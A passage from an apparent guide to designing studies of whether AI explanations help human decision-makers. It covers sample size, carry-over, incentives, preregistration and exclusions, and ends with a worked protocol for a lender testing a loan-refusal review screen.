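To detect a benefit of only 0.09, the average for explanations over AI-only support, a study would therefore need nearly 3,900 people across two groups. Jabbour and colleagues' 457 clinicians were enough to detect a difference of about 0.26. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 11 physicians saw an AI's list of possible diagnoses and 11 didn't. A trial of that size can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.2 or more.

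The lender should choose d by asking what improvement would justify the cost of the new screen, not by looking up what other studies found. Suppose a rise in error recovery from 60% to 80% would justify it. To convert those 20 percentage points into a standardised difference, the lender needs to know how much officers' scores vary.

Officers' scores vary partly because some officers are better than others and partly because of luck, which matters less when each officer sees more wrong refusals. If officers' true recovery rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and each officer sees k wrong refusals, the variance of their scores is about 0.15² + 0.1775 ÷ k. The 0.1775 is the variance of a single hit or miss, averaged over the two groups, minus the part that comes from differences between officers. The number of officers needed per group is 15.7 × variance ÷ 0.20².

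| Wrong refusals among 20 files | Officers per group |
|---|---|
| 1 (5%) | 79 |
| 2 (10%) | 44 |
| 5 (25%) | 23 |
| 10 (50%) | 16 |

Raising the error rate cuts the number of officers needed by four-fifths, which is why researchers are tempted to do it. But even if every officer reviewed an unlimited number of files, the lender would still need nine officers per group to average out the differences between them.

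The fraud experiment had plenty of purchases but only three analysts. The same three worked in every condition, so differences in their skill largely cancelled out, but three people are too few to show how other analysts would respond to an explanation.

The experiment also had few useful cases. At a fraud rate of 15%, the 500 purchases in each condition included only about 75 frauds. If we treat each decision as independent, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more in frauds caught. The fall from 49% with the score alone to around 39% with real explanations was not statistically significant, but it could be either chance or a serious harm that the experiment was too small to confirm.

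### Use each person more than once

If every officer tries both screens, the lender can compare each officer's scores on the two. The study then needs about 15.7 × (1 − r) ÷ d² officers in total, where r is the correlation between officers' scores on the two screens. If r is 0.5, detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes 32 officers, compared with 126 if they were split into two groups, one per screen.

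But an officer who has used the table of points knows that the payment record is on page 9 and may turn to it when he uses the other screen. The lender can have half the officers start with each screen and use different files for the two screens, but this doesn't help if learning carries over more in one direction than the other. Haag left studies in which the same people try both conditions out of his meta-analysis because carry-over makes their results hard to compare with results from separate groups.

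The fraud analysts saw all their conditions in the same order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations as the study went on, which would make SHAP look slower than the placebos. Practice may also explain part of the increase in speed when the score appeared.

Several clinical studies show people the AI's prediction and then its explanation for the same case. In one that the medical-imaging review describes, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last gain wasn't significant, and it could have come from looking at the scan a third time rather than from the heatmap.

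A 2026 study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, used the same three steps and added a check. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation, so that each input appeared with another input's contribution. If doctors do just as well with shuffled explanations, they can't be benefiting from the contents. Ten cases are enough to look for a large effect, but too few to rule out a moderate one.

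In a 2025 trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians planned treatment for a patient with chest pain before and after AI assistance. Physicians were randomly assigned to see a video of either a white man or a Black woman as the patient. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was testing the effect of the patient's identity, since people who know this may monitor their own behaviour. Random assignment makes the comparison between patients sound. The comparison before and after AI assistance is weaker, because physicians also had a second chance to think. Adding a group that reconsidered without AI would separate the effect of the assistance from the effect of reconsidering.

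In the test, the screen should show the answer at the same point as it will at work, which for our officer is at the start.

### Pay for the behaviour that matters at work

In the maze experiments, a larger bonus for correct answers reduced over-reliance. With a flat fee, an explanation may therefore look useless because participants didn't read it, while a large bonus may make participants more careful than people doing the real job. Kaur and colleagues gave everyone a $20 gift card, with a chance to win headphones for thoughtful written answers. The prize probably encouraged better writing, but it didn't reward anyone for catching errors.

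A bonus for each correct decision would also work badly at realistic error rates, because an officer who confirmed all 120 refusals would earn 95% of the maximum. The lender should pay normal wages instead. It should also promise that managers won't see individual scores, because officers who fear looking careless may overturn nothing. If it does offer a bonus, it should weight wrongly confirmed and wrongly overturned refusals by what each mistake costs.

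### Write down the analysis first

Preregistration means publishing the planned measures, comparisons and exclusions before looking at the results. Kaur and colleagues preregistered a survey of 197 data scientists. Half saw genuine charts, and half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw the nonsensical charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as likely to think it was ready to use. Few of them voiced any suspicion. If the researchers had been free to choose a measure after seeing the results, they could have supported either answer to whether data scientists notice nonsensical charts.

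The plan listed eight measures and five comparisons, which makes 40 tests. We would expect two to look significant even if rearranging the charts and switching tools had no effect. Kaur and colleagues didn't correct for this, but readers can allow for it because they know the number of tests. The lender should name one comparison as the main one and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

Exclusions need the same discipline. Kaur and colleagues dropped 56 of 253 responses because the written answers were gibberish or all identical. The experiment on boxes and typical X-rays dropped 54 of its 274 physicians for failing attention checks. Both rules are reasonable, but each removed about a fifth of the sample, which can change a result.

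Losing participants is most dangerous when the screen itself affects who drops out. Suppose the table of points is so tedious that the five least patient officers out of 25 give up. If the lender analyses only those who finish, it will compare 20 patient officers with 25 ordinary ones and attribute the difference to the table. It should analyse all officers in the groups they were randomly assigned to and count unfinished files as confirmed refusals. Haag treats the exclusion of more than 10% of participants as a sign of possible bias. He also warns about participants talking to each other, which is likely among officers who share an office.

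The lender should publish the standard deviations along with the averages. Haag had to leave eight articles out of his meta-analysis because he couldn't obtain their standard deviations.

### A protocol for the loan officer

The lender wants to know whether to add the table of entries and points to the officer's screen. It can leave out the no-AI condition, because officers review only refusals and would know the software's answer anyway. Without that condition, the study can't show whether the software helps, but the lender isn't planning to remove it.

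With six wrong refusals per officer, the formula gives 21 officers per group. The lender recruits 25, in case some drop out.

| | |
|---|---|
| Main question | Do officers overturn more wrong refusals with the table than with AI-only support? |
| Participants | 75 officers who already review refusals, from every branch |
| Screens, with 25 officers each | AI-only: the refusal and the score. Placebo: the same, plus a table of the application number, branch and date received, with page numbers. Real: the same, plus the table of entries and points, with page numbers |
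| Assignment | A computer takes the officers in each branch three at a time and gives each a different screen at random |
| Files | 120 past refusals that two senior officers have checked separately. Six are wrong: two include another customer's missed payments, two have a mistyped income, and two count a payment missed more than three years ago |
| Procedure | Ten practice files, then two mornings of sixty files at four minutes each. Officers know that some refusals may be wrong, but not how many. They agree not to discuss the files |
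| Pay | Normal wages; managers don't see individual scores |
| Main measure | Each officer's share of the six wrong refusals overturned |
| Other measures | Right refusals overturned, time per file, wrong entries found but not acted on, and ratings of the screen |
| Exclusions | Only officers who never open a file. Unfinished files count as confirmed refusals |
| Failure | Officers with the table overturn fewer than 90% of the wrong refusals or more than 2% of the right ones, or the 95% interval for their advantage over AI-only support includes zero |

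If all 25 officers with the table finish, they will review 150 wrong refusals and 2,850 right ones. The table passes if they overturn at least 135 of the wrong refusals (90%) and no more than 57 of the right ones (2%). A table with a true recovery rate of exactly 90% would miss the first target about half the time, even though it meets the lender's specification. If the lender finds that too strict, it has to change the target before the first morning of the study.

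The table could pass and still do no better than the placebo. The lender would then have no evidence that the points helped, and a reminder to open the file might work just as well.

If the table fails, the lender keeps the current screen and looks at which of the three kinds of error officers missed. The table will probably have worked well for some group of officers, such as those with more than ten years' experience or those in the northern branches. That result would justify another study with that group, but not installing the table.
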